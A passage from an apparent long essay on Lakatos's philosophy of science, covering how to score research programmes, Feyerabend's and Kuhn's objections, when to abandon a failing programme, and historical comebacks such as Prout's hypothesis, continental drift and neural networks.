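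By 1924 the record was worse. Physicists had patched the formula for molecules of two atoms, replacing m² with m(m+1). The original formula implied that the frequencies of certain lines go up as 1, 3, 5 and so on, but the patched one gives 2, 4, 6, which fitted the measurements. Alfred Landé explained some double lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium with a rule he made up for the purpose. The Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory, new that year, made predictions that were not refuted until 1925, so a scorer in 1924 would have had to record them as untested. Experimenters were also finding facts faster than the programme could explain them.

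Bohr's correction of 1913 and the m(m+1) of the 1920s look alike, since in both cases someone altered a formula after it had missed. But the motion of the nucleus followed from mechanics that Bohr was already using, and he could not choose the size of the correction. Nothing in the programme gave a reason for m(m+1), except that it worked. (It was right, as it happens, and wave mechanics later explained it. An ad hoc change is not necessarily a false one.)

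"Degenerating" was therefore a fair verdict on the programme in 1924, but in 1925 the programme produced two ideas that are still part of physics. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the exclusion principle to explain why some predicted spectral lines never appeared. The principle also made sense of the periodic table and predicted facts that nobody knew. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed that electrons spin, although by their own calculation the electron's surface would have to move faster than light.

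The rival programme began in 1924, when Louis de Broglie proposed that electrons behave like waves. His theory explained Bohr's rule for the permitted orbits, and it led to the discovery in 1927 that electrons scatter off a crystal as waves would. But in 1924 wave mechanics was itself a young programme, and a scorer could have said only that it was worth watching. Lakatos thought it was mere coincidence that wave mechanics appeared just as Bohr's programme was failing.

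Lakatos had the advantage of hindsight over anyone scoring at the time. He counted electron spin as part of Bohr's original plan, while admitting that Bohr accepted it only in 1926. In a paper reprinted in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), he argued that spin fits naturally into the original outline. It may, but many ideas seem to fit a plan once they have worked. Allan, who mostly agrees with Lakatos, regards this as an unsolved problem in *Imre Lakatos and a Theory of Rationality* (2016), because without clear rules a historian can choose which ideas to count as the plan. Someone scoring a current programme can avoid this problem by writing down the plan as its members describe it today.

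Programmes are hard to score even in hindsight. Hans Radder argued that Lakatos had got the degenerating phase of Bohr's programme basically wrong, and that Lakatos's concepts could not account for what happened. Carrier replied in *Lakatos und Bohrs Programm* that Lakatos's account needed only a slight change and that Radder had misapplied the theory. If two philosophers can disagree like this about one of the best-documented episodes in physics, anyone scoring a live programme should expect to make mistakes.

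### Programmes that cannot be tested yet

Lakatos had no separate category for a programme that is sound but stuck. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes one. A programme is stagnant, on this view, if it meets four criteria:

1. It has gone without confirmed predictions for so long that its own members see a crisis. How long that takes depends on the field, but a cautious limit is the remaining lifetime of the people who proposed the theory.
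2. No rival is doing better.
3. The obstacle is outside the programme, such as the cost of an experiment or the limits of technology. Wrong predictions and badly posed problems do not qualify.
4. The problem is still important enough to be worth the effort.

Branahl's main test case is the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Physicists have proposed hundreds of extensions since the 1970s, and no experiment has confirmed any of them. Some of these theories concern energies around 10¹⁵ GeV (a unit of energy in particle physics), but today's best collider reaches about 10⁴. A planned successor might reach 10⁵ in about forty years, and a generous estimate for a different technology is 10⁷, which is still a hundred million times too low. One of these theories could therefore be correct, and its supporters could do everything right, without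 ever seeing it confirmed. Many theories, though, predicted particles that existing colliders should have found and did not, and Branahl counts those branches as degenerating.

Lakatos used the word "stagnating" for a programme whose theory lags behind the facts, so that it can only explain afterwards what others have found, and he treated this as degeneration. Branahl's stagnant programmes have the opposite problem, since their theories are far ahead of any possible experiment. Branahl's new category is useful because scorers who use it have to ask why the results are missing. It also changes the advice, since people tend to leave a degenerating programme, while Branahl would have them continue a stagnant one or at most pause it.

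Branahl's criteria are too easy to meet. He takes continued funding and a large number of researchers as signs of importance, but a failing programme can have both. Members of any programme can also blame missing equipment for a lack of progress. A reasonable check is whether they can name the missing instrument and say what it would show. Branahl's other example, the attempt to unite quantum theory with gravity, does poorly on this check because, by his own account, there are not even widely accepted ideas for experiments. His category also doesn't indicate how long an obstacle will last, which matters a great deal to someone with a deadline.

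### How far back to look

A programme's record can look good or bad depending on the period examined. Between 1914 and 1924, Bohr's programme explained the double lines of hydrogen, and experimenters confirmed three new series. Someone who looked only at 1923 and 1924 would have found one new series, Landé's made-up rule, and a growing number of unexplained results.

Even that comparison is too favourable to the programme. The series found in 1922 and 1924 confirmed a formula from 1913, so they were not evidence for anything that Bohr's followers had done since. A programme can keep having its old predictions confirmed for years after it has stopped producing good new ones, and a scorer who counts confirmations by the date of the test will miss this. Counting by the date of the prediction avoids the mistake but is unfair to recent work, which nobody has had time to test, so it is best to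 record both dates.

The order of theory and evidence also matters. Lakatos imagined a scientist who develops four theories, each better than the last, after experimenters have already collected all the relevant facts. Lakatos denied that this was empirical progress, however well the theories fit, because they had led to no new facts. If the facts had come later, the same theories and evidence would have counted as a success.

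The period should therefore be at least as long as a test usually takes in the field. A few months may be enough for a method that researchers can try on existing software, whereas particle physicists may need decades. The scorer should choose the period before looking at the record, because otherwise supporters and critics will each choose one that suits their view. If the right length is in doubt, it is worth reporting results for both a long and a short period. A programme that looks good over ten years and bad over two has probably slowed down, which neither result would show alone.

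### Milestones

A programme's members can make scoring easier by writing down in advance what they expect to achieve and by when. This makes it harder to claim later that a result was part of the plan all along. It also helps with the problem of novelty, since a dated prediction shows that nobody built the theory to fit the result, and historians do not have to guess at motives. If rivals do the same, it will be clear whether only one side predicted the result.

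It is dangerous to treat a milestone as a promise to stop if the programme misses it. Popper similarly wanted scientists to name in advance an observation that would refute their theory. Lakatos replied that a Newtonian might have been as baffled as a Marxist if asked what would make him give up his theory. Suppose that a funder in 1913 had agreed with Bohr to end his project if anyone found a hydrogen line that did not fit his formula. Fowler had apparently found a whole series of such lines the year before, so the agreement would have ended the project immediately.

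Ignoring missed milestones is no better, because then a programme's members can always ask for another year. Bohr's answer to Fowler suggests a middle way. He explained the failure in a way that predicted something others could check within months. A missed milestone should therefore prompt a review in which the members explain what went wrong and replace the old prediction with a new, dated one. The scorer counts how often this happens. A programme on its fifth replacement has a bad score, though whether a bad score obliges anyone to stop is a separate question.

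### Predictions about methods

Lakatos was writing about theories, while most alignment agendas aim to produce a method that works. Such an agenda predicts that its method will succeed in a certain case. The prediction is novel if the developers did not tune the method on that case and rival approaches gave no reason to expect it to succeed there.

This excludes a lot of what looks like progress. Lakatos remarked that someone who goes from "swan A is white" to "all swans are white" may discover only that swan B is white too. A team that makes one chatbot more honest and then does the same with a very similar chatbot has made that kind of discovery. It would be more impressive if the method worked on a different kind of system, or where people had good reason to expect it to fail. Researchers who study the inside of a model could make a novel prediction if they used what they see there to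 predict that the model will misbehave on an input nobody has tried.

The ad hoc changes have counterparts as well. Suppose users find a wording that makes a model ignore its rules, and the developers train it to refuse that wording. This fixes that failure but predicts nothing else. If the developers add that the model will now resist other tricks of the same kind, they have made a testable prediction. Fifty successful repairs such as these, none based on an idea of why the model misbehaves, would be immature science in Lakatos's sense.

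He called such work worthless on the whole, which is too harsh for engineering, where a repair that works is useful. But alignment researchers want methods for systems more capable than any that exist, and a collection of repairs gives little reason to think that the next system will behave as intended.

Meehl's observation applies here too. The more tests a team runs, the easier it is to show that "our method does better than the standard one", since even a tiny advantage will eventually appear. More tests make it harder to defend the claim that "our method catches at least 95 out of 100 deceptive answers from a model we have never used", because they will expose a method that catches only 90. That makes the second claim the better one to record as a prediction.

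Lakatos's advice does not carry over in one respect. He let theorists with a good plan leave anomalies for later, even technologically urgent ones. Developers of a method can do that early on, but not once people rely on it. The score for a method therefore needs to include its known failures and how much harm each could do.

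## What a bad record obliges anyone to do

Lakatos was inconsistent about whether members of a programme may continue it after they and the scorers agree that it has been degenerating for ten years. He had defined rejecting a programme as deciding to stop working on it, which sounds like an instruction, but when critics asked when to reject one, he answered that he was not giving instructions.

Lakatos's toughest critic was his close friend Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Berkeley. In *For and Against Method*, a collection of their letters and lectures, Motterlini quotes Feyerabend's story of how Lakatos cornered him at a party in 1970 and proposed a joint book. Feyerabend would attack the idea that science has rational rules, and Lakatos would defend it. Feyerabend published his half in 1975 as *Against Method*, dedicated to Lakatos as "Friend and Fellow-Anarchist".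 Lakatos had died the year before without writing his half.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Lakatos and Feyerabend agreed about a good deal. In "Consolations for the Specialist", his essay in the 1970 volume that Lakatos edited with Musgrave, Feyerabend defended what he called the principle of tenacity. Under this principle, scientists should pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even when it runs into considerable difficulties. He argued that theories can improve and may later explain facts they could not handle at first. Experimenters also make mistakes that take time to sort out. It took about twenty-five years, for example, to explain Miller's ether wind results satisfactorily. And a test of a new theory usually depends on other sciences, which may not have caught up. Nobody could have expected a good theory of vision to arrive at the same time as Copernicus's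 astronomy and the telescope.

Feyerabend then turned this reasoning on Lakatos, who had said that we should judge a programme only in the long run. Lakatos had complained that naive falsificationists drop theories that might have recovered. If he sets a limit of, say, twenty years, the same complaint applies to him, because a failing programme might recover in the twenty-first. As Feyerabend put it, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" If Lakatos sets no limit, nobody can break his rules by persisting, because a scientist can always reply that the recovery is still to come. Feyerabend wrote that the standards are then only a "verbal ornament".

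Chapter 16 of *Against Method* takes the argument further. Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, describes how Feyerabend distinguished two ways of using the same standards. A conservative treats degeneration as a good enough reason to leave a programme, while a liberal gives it no weight in that decision. Lakatos's standards permit both attitudes. If the conservatives win and the programme dies, then on Feyerabend's account they won a power struggle, and reason had little to do with it. He also imagined an anarchist in the time of Copernicus who follows no fixed rules and defends whatever suits him for the time being. Nothing this man did would violate Lakatos's standards, so they could not distinguish him from a rational scientist. In his own summary of the chapter, which the blog post *Feyerabend 16* (2018) reproduces, Feyerabend wrote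 that Lakatos's philosophy "appears liberal only because it is an anarchism in disguise". (By anarchism he meant opposition to universal rules of method. Farrell stresses that he did not think every theory as good as every other.)

Feyerabend's favourite examples of valuable ideas that a strict limit might have killed were atoms and the moving Earth. Some ancient Greeks held that the Earth moves, and most astronomers thought the idea ridiculous until Copernicus revived it. Both examples are weak evidence of how often a limit would do such harm, because each was a loose idea that later programmes picked up, and neither had one plan that its supporters followed through the centuries when it was out of favour.

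A better example comes from Lakatos's colleague Peter Urbach, who in 1974, with Lakatos's active help, compared two programmes in the study of intelligence. Researchers in one attributed differences in average test scores between groups to environment, and researchers in the other attributed them to heredity. Urbach judged the environmental programme to be degenerating by comparison. Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, quotes a passage in which Lakatos describes philosophy of science as a "watchdog" that tries to overrule the defenders of degenerating programmes, and names environmentalist theories of intelligence as a possible case. Then in 1987 James Flynn reported large gains in test scores from one generation to the next in fourteen countries. Heredity could not explain them, since the high scorers were the children and grandchildren of the low scorers. According to the Stanford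 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the environmental programme ahead. Flynn compared generations, so his result shows that environment can produce large gaps, but it does not settle what produces any other gap. Anyone who had abandoned the environmental programme in 1974 because of Urbach's judgement would have left the one that later did better.

So the danger on that side is real, though one case in a politically charged field is little evidence of how common it is. Feyerabend's argument on the other side is weaker than it looks. It resembles the puzzle about the heap of sand, in which adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. One more year never seems to turn patience into stubbornness either. But someone who stops after twenty bad years is acting on much more evidence than a naive falsificationist who stops after one bad result, so it is wrong to treat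 the two as making nearly the same mistake.

The puzzle does expose a gap in Lakatos's theory, however. Any exact limit is a little arbitrary, like the age of eighteen for legal adulthood in many countries, but there are reasons to rule out five or fifty. The corresponding reasons for a research programme would concern how likely a recovery still is and what would be lost by waiting for one, and Lakatos's standards cover neither.

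### Kuhn's demand

Kuhn made a similar complaint in "Reflections on my Critics", his reply in the same 1970 volume. He wrote that Lakatos must specify criteria that scientists can use at the time to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one, and that otherwise "he has told us nothing at all". This demand differs from Feyerabend's dilemma, though people often cite the two together, and it is easier to meet. A scorer in 1924 could have judged Bohr's programme degenerating without knowing what would happen in 1925. Lakatos replied, fairly, that he had given such criteria, and guessed that Kuhn's real worry was the missing time limit.

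Kuhn also offered a weaker reading of Lakatos, which he thought was probably the right one. On this reading, scientists must keep asking whether their programme is progressing or degenerating, reach an answer, and stay or leave accordingly, but Lakatos gives them no rule for doing so. Answering is more like making a value judgement than weighing something on a scale. Kuhn thought these duties still mattered, because a field whose members felt no need to face the question would develop differently. He also thought it healthy that scientists with the same evidence would answer differently, since even the most careful judgement may be wrong and disagreement spreads the group's risk.

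This reading clears Lakatos of the charge of saying nothing, but only by attributing to him an instruction he refused to give, that scientists should leave any programme they judge to be degenerating.

### Judging without advising

Lakatos answered both critics in a note to his essay on the history of science and its rational reconstructions. He accused them of confusing the appraisal of a programme with firm advice about what to do. In his view a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but she must not deny its poor public record. He compared her to a gambler, who can be perfectly rational in playing a risky game so long as she does not deceive herself about the risk. (He did not keep entirely clear of advice, since the same note urges journal editors and research foundations to turn such programmes away.)

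On this view, a bad record obliges a programme's members only to admit it. A team that leaves four missed milestones out of a grant application violates this duty. So does a professor who tells a new student that the breakthrough is close without mentioning that the professor's own supervisor said the same twenty years earlier.

Feyerabend thought the duty was laughable. Motterlini opens his book with an invented dialogue, paraphrased from what Feyerabend and Lakatos had published, in which Feyerabend imagines a thief who may steal as much as he likes and whom the police praise as honest, provided he admits to stealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the comparison to a country whose police may judge people to be criminals or law-abiding but may never arrest anyone, and it is hard to see how such a country differs from one without police. Motterlini also borrows Musgrave's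 joke about a cookbook author who explains how to make a good pizza, then adds that he is not telling readers what to do, only to keep a record of what they do.

The police comparison counts against Lakatos because he did want something like police powers. He wrote of watchdogs, and of a statute book that outsiders could use to judge science. The comparison is less damaging to the idea of appraisal itself. Doctors tell patients that their blood pressure is too high, and credit agencies rate companies' debts, but neither can force anyone to act. People act on these judgements because they already want to live longer or get their money back. An appraisal becomes advice once somebody adds an aim to it. The thief is also a poor comparison because theft harms someone else, while a scientist who works on a hopeless theory at her own expense mostly harms herself. That changes when she takes public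 money or students, or when other people are relying on the result.

Farrell doubts that anyone can separate appraisal from advice even this far. A scientist who knows how her colleagues will judge a theory will try to produce theories that pass, so the criteria guide her work whatever Lakatos called them. This is surely right about how people build theories, but it has less bearing on whether to leave a programme. Members who learn that their programme has scored badly for lack of novel predictions have a reason to look for some, and they can do that without leaving.

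Lakatos never published a fuller answer, though Feyerabend sent him draft after draft of the argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surviving letters contain no counterargument, but they do contain threats, such as a promise to take Feyerabend into pieces so small that only an electron microscope could find him. Forrai suggests that Lakatos may have had nothing better to offer. The encyclopedia's entry, revised in June 2026, describes the dilemma as "still, very much, an open problem" for Lakatos's methodology. Musgrave, who co-wrote the entry, had tried to solve the problem fifty years earlier.

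### From a record to a recommendation

Philip Quinn's 1972 article "Methodological Appraisal and Heuristic Advice" treated the relation between appraisal and advice as a problem for Lakatos's theory. Musgrave, a former student of Lakatos, took up the same difficulty in *Method or Madness?* (1976), asking in its subtitle whether anyone can rescue the methodology from epistemological anarchism. Lakatos and his student John Worrall held that a methodology does not advise scientists. Musgrave disagreed, and the article *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* examines his attempt to prove deductively that it does.

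A proof of that kind has to get from an appraisal of the past to advice about the future, and it does not follow from twenty years of failure that the twenty-first will be a failure too. It therefore needs a further premise, roughly that programmes which have done well lately tend to do better in the near future than programmes which have done badly. Popper had tried to keep assumptions like this out of science altogether, but Lakatos came to think that was impossible and asked him to allow a "whiff" of them. Lakatos wanted them to explain why theories that pass tests should be nearer the truth, but they would serve here too. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos uses such a premise to conclude that scientists should give most, but not all, of their effort and money to the progressive programme.

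Musgrave's repair is similar. As Farrell reports it, he followed Kuhn in addressing the advice to the scientific community instead of to each scientist. Most scientists should work on the programme that looks better, and fewer on the degenerating one. This handles both sides of the dilemma rather well. Some people keep working on the degenerating programme, so it can still recover. The advice also rules something out, because it would be a mistake for nearly everyone in a field to stay with that programme.

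But a researcher who hears that most people on her programme should leave still does not know whether she should. Musgrave's "fewer" also has no lower limit. A field could go from a hundred people on the failing programme to twenty, then five, then one, and at each step Feyerabend could ask why those remaining shouldn't stay a little longer. The advice also depends on having a better rival to move to, so it does not help the members of a degenerating programme that has none.

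In a footnote, Kuhn imagined making this sort of advice exact by working out a probability for each competing theory and assigning a matching share of the profession to it. He meant this as a reduction to absurdity, but it is less absurd than he thought. Funding bodies do something similar every year when they divide a budget between rival approaches, although few write the probabilities down.

The repair also depends on the premise that a bad record predicts a bad future. Motterlini's Lakatos says that in the history of physics, nobody who stuck to a highly degenerating programme when a progressive one was available ever managed to reverse the situation. If that is true, a bad record is a very good reason to leave, at least for physicists who have a progressive alternative. But it is a claim about how often programmes recover, and the dialogue gives no count of cases to support it. A supporter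 would also have to say how bad "highly degenerating" is, since otherwise any programme that recovers can be said not to have been highly degenerating.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The wave theory of light was not clearly the best theory available when Augustin Fresnel began to work on it in the early nineteenth century, and it became the best largely because of his work. If scientists may work only on the theory with the most evidence, then Fresnel was irrational, and so were many others who changed science.

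The American philosopher Larry Laudan dealt with such cases in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by separating the decision to accept a theory from the decision to pursue it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, for example by building a bridge that will fall down if it is false, while pursuing it means working on it to find out what it can do. Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theories of the programme with the best overall record of solving problems, and may pursue any programme that has been solving problems faster than its rivals. Suppose one programme has solved a hundred problems in fifty years but only one in the last five, and a younger programme has solved ten, eight of them in the last five years. By Laudan's tests, it is rational to rely on the older programme while working on the younger one.

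A scientist can stay with a programme and admit its poor record without contradicting herself, because staying does not commit her to believing it. This makes better sense of Lakatos's note. It also explains why physicists could reasonably keep using the conservation of energy while some of them worked on theories without it.

But Laudan's test for pursuit does not protect a degenerating programme, because such a programme has been solving problems slowly, if at all, and the test favours a faster rival. The test does protect young programmes, but Lakatos had already protected those. Someone also has to choose the period over which to measure the speed, and Feyerabend can ask why they did not choose a longer one.

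Philosophers now discuss the second of Laudan's decisions as a question of pursuit-worthiness. The answer can depend on a programme's speed, but also on how valuable a success would be, how much the work costs, and what else the same people could be doing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had part of this idea around 1900, when he wrote about the economy of research and pointed out that it can be sensible to test an unlikely hypothesis first if the test is cheap. Two programmes with equally bad records may therefore deserve different treatment if one needs a new particle collider and the other needs two people and a computer.

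Costs and chances also provide an answer to "why not wait a little longer?" Let p be the chance that the next year's work brings a comeback, V the value of a comeback, and c the cost of the year, including whatever its members would otherwise have achieved. Another year is worthwhile if

p × V > c

The chance p usually falls with each bad year. In an invented example, a programme has even odds of being sound. A sound programme has one chance in ten of a comeback in any year, and an unsound one has none. At the beginning p is 5 per cent. After ten years without a comeback, the programme has about a 26 per cent chance of being sound, and p is about 2.6 per cent. After twenty years p is about 1.1 per cent. If a comeback is worth fifty times the cost of a year's work, it makes sense to stop after fourteen bad years. If it is worth two hundred times that cost, it makes sense to stop after twenty-eight.

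On these assumptions, each extra year brings a smaller chance of success than the one before, and eventually another year is not worth funding. This limit is no more arbitrary than the numbers behind it. The calculation works only if there has been a chance for a sound programme's soundness to become evident, so it does not apply to a stagnant programme that still lacks an instrument it needs.

Urgency affects the decision through V and c. In an epidemic, a team with a slow but promising vaccine design may be right to set it aside, even if its record is excellent, and help with a design that will be ready in months. So urgency can be a reason to stop work on a progressive programme, which Lakatos's standards would never justify. It can also be a reason to continue with a degenerating one, if nothing else could be ready in time. But people in a hurry may also judge a programme on a shorter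 record, and urgency does not make a short record any more reliable.

This partly answers Feyerabend, because it shows that a time limit need not be arbitrary and gives advice that a scientist can disobey. The rest of his objection now applies to the estimates. Supporters of a programme will say that a sound one has a one in five chance of recovering in any year, and critics will say one in fifty, much as his liberals and conservatives chose whichever attitude they liked. But their disagreement is more useful than the one he described, because part of it is about how often programmes in a similar state have recovered, which historians can investigate. They cannot investigate V in the same way, because how much a result is worth, compared with the other things the same people could do, depends on what somebody wants it for.

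Lakatos's methodology can't supply a reason to stop work on a programme at one date instead of another. His scorers record a programme's predictions, tests, patches and rivals. The reason has to come from facts they leave out, such as what the researchers are paid, how long they will live, or who is waiting for the answer. Often it is the end of a grant. A better reason might be that the result would be useless after a certain date, if anyone can say when that date is.

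## How long recoveries have taken

There seems to be no list of research programmes that once looked beaten and what became of each. Historians have written about a handful of famous comebacks. Other researchers have counted things that resemble programmes in some ways, such as neglected papers and unproved mathematical conjectures.

The length of a recovery depends on when you start counting. Historians often count from the year someone proposed the idea, but a person deciding whether to stop working on an idea needs a shorter figure, counted from when informed people began to give up on it.

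### Prout's whole numbers and the motion of molecules

In 1815 William Prout, a physician, claimed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole number. This would make sense if all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms. Some elements did not fit. Chlorine, for example, weighs about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen. In Lakatos's version of the story, Prout blamed impure samples, and his followers set out to overturn the accepted methods of purifying chemicals, often with success. (Lakatos admitted in a footnote that the real Prout had denied there were any misfits, and had declared that chlorine weighed exactly 36.)

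The Belgian chemist Jean Stas got tired of measurements that didn't fit the hypothesis and concluded in 1860 that it was "without foundations". Another chemist, Marignac, replied at once that Stas's experiments might be exact and the methods still imperfect. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but the theories he built on this were false and led to no new facts.

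Everyone involved had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school, and Frederick Soddy in particular, dropped this assumption after 1910. They found that an element can have several varieties, now called isotopes, which differ in weight but react alike chemically. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms that weigh about 35 and atoms that weigh about 37. Soddy compared the careful measurements of the previous century to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

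By then about a century had passed since Prout's paper, and about fifty years since Stas gave up. The idea came from research on radioactivity, which Lakatos called a distant programme, and not from Prout's followers. He noted that the Proutians never dreamt of separating elements by physical means, such as a powerful centrifuge. James Clerk Maxwell considered physical separation in 1871, but used it to argue against the Proutians. He said that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, people would be able to separate them, and nobody could. Chemists discovered a heavier variety of hydrogen in 1931.

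It is harder to say how long the kinetic theory of heat took to recover, because there was no year in which physicists in general gave up on molecules. Its rival, thermodynamics, dealt only with measurable quantities such as temperature. According to the philosopher Alan Chalmers, experiments supported both theories, but thermodynamics made progress on two problems that had troubled the atomists, one of which was how to measure the tendency of substances to combine. The kinetic theory had trailed for decades when Einstein and Smoluchowski explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small grains, which Lakatos reckoned had been in dispute for nearly a century. Unlike Prout's followers, supporters of the kinetic theory won by working on their own programme.

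### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Most Earth scientists dismissed the idea, partly because he had no convincing account of what could move a continent. In North America the question seemed settled against drift after petroleum geologists held a symposium on it in 1926, according to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*. Elsewhere a minority kept working on the idea. The historian Henry Frankel attributed the difference to local geology, since rocks in some places make drift look more plausible. In 1928 Arthur Holmes gave supporters an explanation of the forces involved, though it was not quite right.

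Pellegrini (2019) dates the acceptance of drift to the 1960s, after new evidence from paleomagnetism, the study of the magnetism that rocks acquired when they formed. In 1963 Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, explained the magnetic stripes that surveys had found on the sea floor by proposing that new sea floor takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it forms, and that the field reverses from time to time. A leading group of American researchers objected that the magnetic data were unreliable, but changed their minds in 1966 and 1967. By the end of 1967 almost everyone who had followed the matter accepted that the sea floor spreads. That was 55 years after Wegener's proposal, about 40 after the symposium, and 37 after his death in 1930.

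It is debatable whether Wegener's programme made this comeback or a new one merely shared his conclusion. Wegener thought that continents plough through the ocean floor. In plate tectonics, the theory that geologists adopted, continents and ocean floor move together as parts of large plates. Caamaño-Alegre (2016), in *Drift Theory and Plate Tectonics*, thinks the philosopher Rachel Laudan convincingly dismissed attempts to describe the change in Lakatos's or Kuhn's terms. Prout's case raises a similar doubt, because atomic nuclei contain neutrons as well as protons (hydrogen nuclei). If a programme must keep its hard core intact to make a comeback, there have been fewer comebacks than people think.

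### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* that the simplest networks cannot learn certain easy tasks, such as telling whether exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers could do these tasks, but nobody had a practical way to train them. Many researchers left the field, though people still argue about how much the book caused this.

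In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which works backwards through a network's layers to find how much each connection contributed to an error, could train larger neural networks. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people had noticed. Interest in neural networks revived but then fell again, and by the late 1990s many researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The basic method was decades old, but they had over a million labelled pictures and fast graphics chips to train it on. The leading AI systems today are neural networks.

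Neural networks took 17 years to recover the first time and roughly 15 the second. Much of what brought about the second recovery came from outside the programme, since chipmakers had developed the chips for video games.

### Urbach's verdict on the IQ debate

Peter Urbach's case is unusual because he used Lakatos's own terms to judge a dispute that was still going on. In 1974 he judged the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ scores to be degenerating compared with the hereditary one.

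Thirteen years after Urbach's paper, Flynn's report of large IQ gains between generations reversed which research programme looked stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Urbach's paper as "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's methodology, but grants that the methodology allows for such reversals.

Thirteen years may not be the length of a recovery, though. The gains seem to have surprised both sides, and Lakatos gave most credit to a programme that predicts a fact in advance. By that rule, Flynn's discovery counted against the hereditarians more than it counted for the environmentalists. Urbach may also have misjudged the programmes in 1974, in which case the thirteen years only measure how long his mistake took to show. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay argues that test-based research on intelligence was degenerate for most of the twentieth century, because researchers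 defined, measured and explained intelligence circularly. If he is right, both programmes Urbach compared were in poor shape, and it matters less which one was ahead.

### Programmes that never came back

René Descartes held that a vortex of fluid carries the planets round the Sun. Newton published his rival theory in 1687. Lakatos says people in general took about a hundred years to accept the planets' elliptical orbits as crucial evidence against Descartes. During that time Descartes's followers tried to restate Newton's gravitation in terms of their fluid, but their restatements predicted nothing new. Nobody has revived the vortex theory since.

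Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, then spent about a decade trying and failing to fit it into the older physics. He later called these attempts futile, and recalled that many colleagues saw in them "something bordering on a tragedy".

| Programme | Proposed | Low point | What ended the wait | Wait from low point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prout's whole-number weights | 1815 | 1860, Stas gives up | Isotopes, after 1910 | About 50 years |
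| Kinetic theory of heat | 1850s, in its modern form | No clear date | Theory of Brownian motion, 1905 | Decades |
| Continental drift | 1912 | 1926 symposium | Magnetic stripes on the sea floor, 1963–67 | About 40 years |
| Neural networks, first revival | Late 1950s | 1969, *Perceptrons* | Backpropagation, 1986 | 17 years |
| Neural networks, second revival | | Late 1990s | Image contest, 2012 | About 15 years |
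| Environmental explanation of IQ gaps | Before 1974 | 1974, Urbach | Flynn's data, 1987 | 13 years |
| Descartes's vortices | 1644 | 1700s | Nothing | No comeback |
| Planck's attempt to absorb the quantum | 1900 | About 1910 | Nothing | No comeback |

The attempt to save energy conservation inside the nucleus recovered faster than any of these, in about three years, from 1933 to 1936.

The table doesn't show how often beaten programmes recover, because it leaves out ordinary failures, as do Lakatos's own examples. People remember Prout and Wegener because they turned out to be partly right, and historians remember Descartes's vortices and Planck's lost decade because of who was involved. The chance of recovery is the number of comebacks divided by the number of programmes that once looked equally bad, and only the first number is even roughly known. The five recoveries in the table would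 imply a chance of one in twenty if a hundred programmes had looked that bad, and one in two thousand if ten thousand had.

The lengths of the waits may be misleading too. A programme that has two bad years and then recovers makes a dull story, so quick recoveries are probably missing from the table. Programmes that are still waiting are missing as well, and some of those could take longer than Prout's. The two omissions push the average in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. (Someone who drew up this table in 1950 would have put continental drift among the failures.)

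### Papers that woke up late

Databases of scientific papers avoid the problem of fame because they include forgotten papers too. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers from over a century. They imagined a straight line from the citations a paper gets in its first year to those it gets in its best year. The score, B, measures how far the paper stays below that line on the way:

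B = sum, from t = 0 to the best year, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper gets no citations for twenty years and then twenty in the next year, its best. The line rises by one citation a year, so B is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19, or 190, which would put the paper in the top 1 per cent. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002.

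The fifteen papers with the highest scores lay dormant for between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67. These figures are a poor guide to typical delays, because a long dormancy contributes to a high score. The scores form a continuous range, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and this is more informative. Among the thousand papers with the highest scores, about 80 per cent got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, which resembles what happened to Prout's hypothesis. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that lay dormant for decades until a new experimental technique revived them.

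Ke and colleagues left out nearly 13 million papers that had never been cited, so their results cannot give the odds that a neglected paper will later be recognised. One of the team, Filippo Radicchi, said of a paper with no citations after ten years, "My guess is it will continue to have zero citations forever" (Cressey 2015, *‘Sleeping beauty’ papers slumber for decades*).

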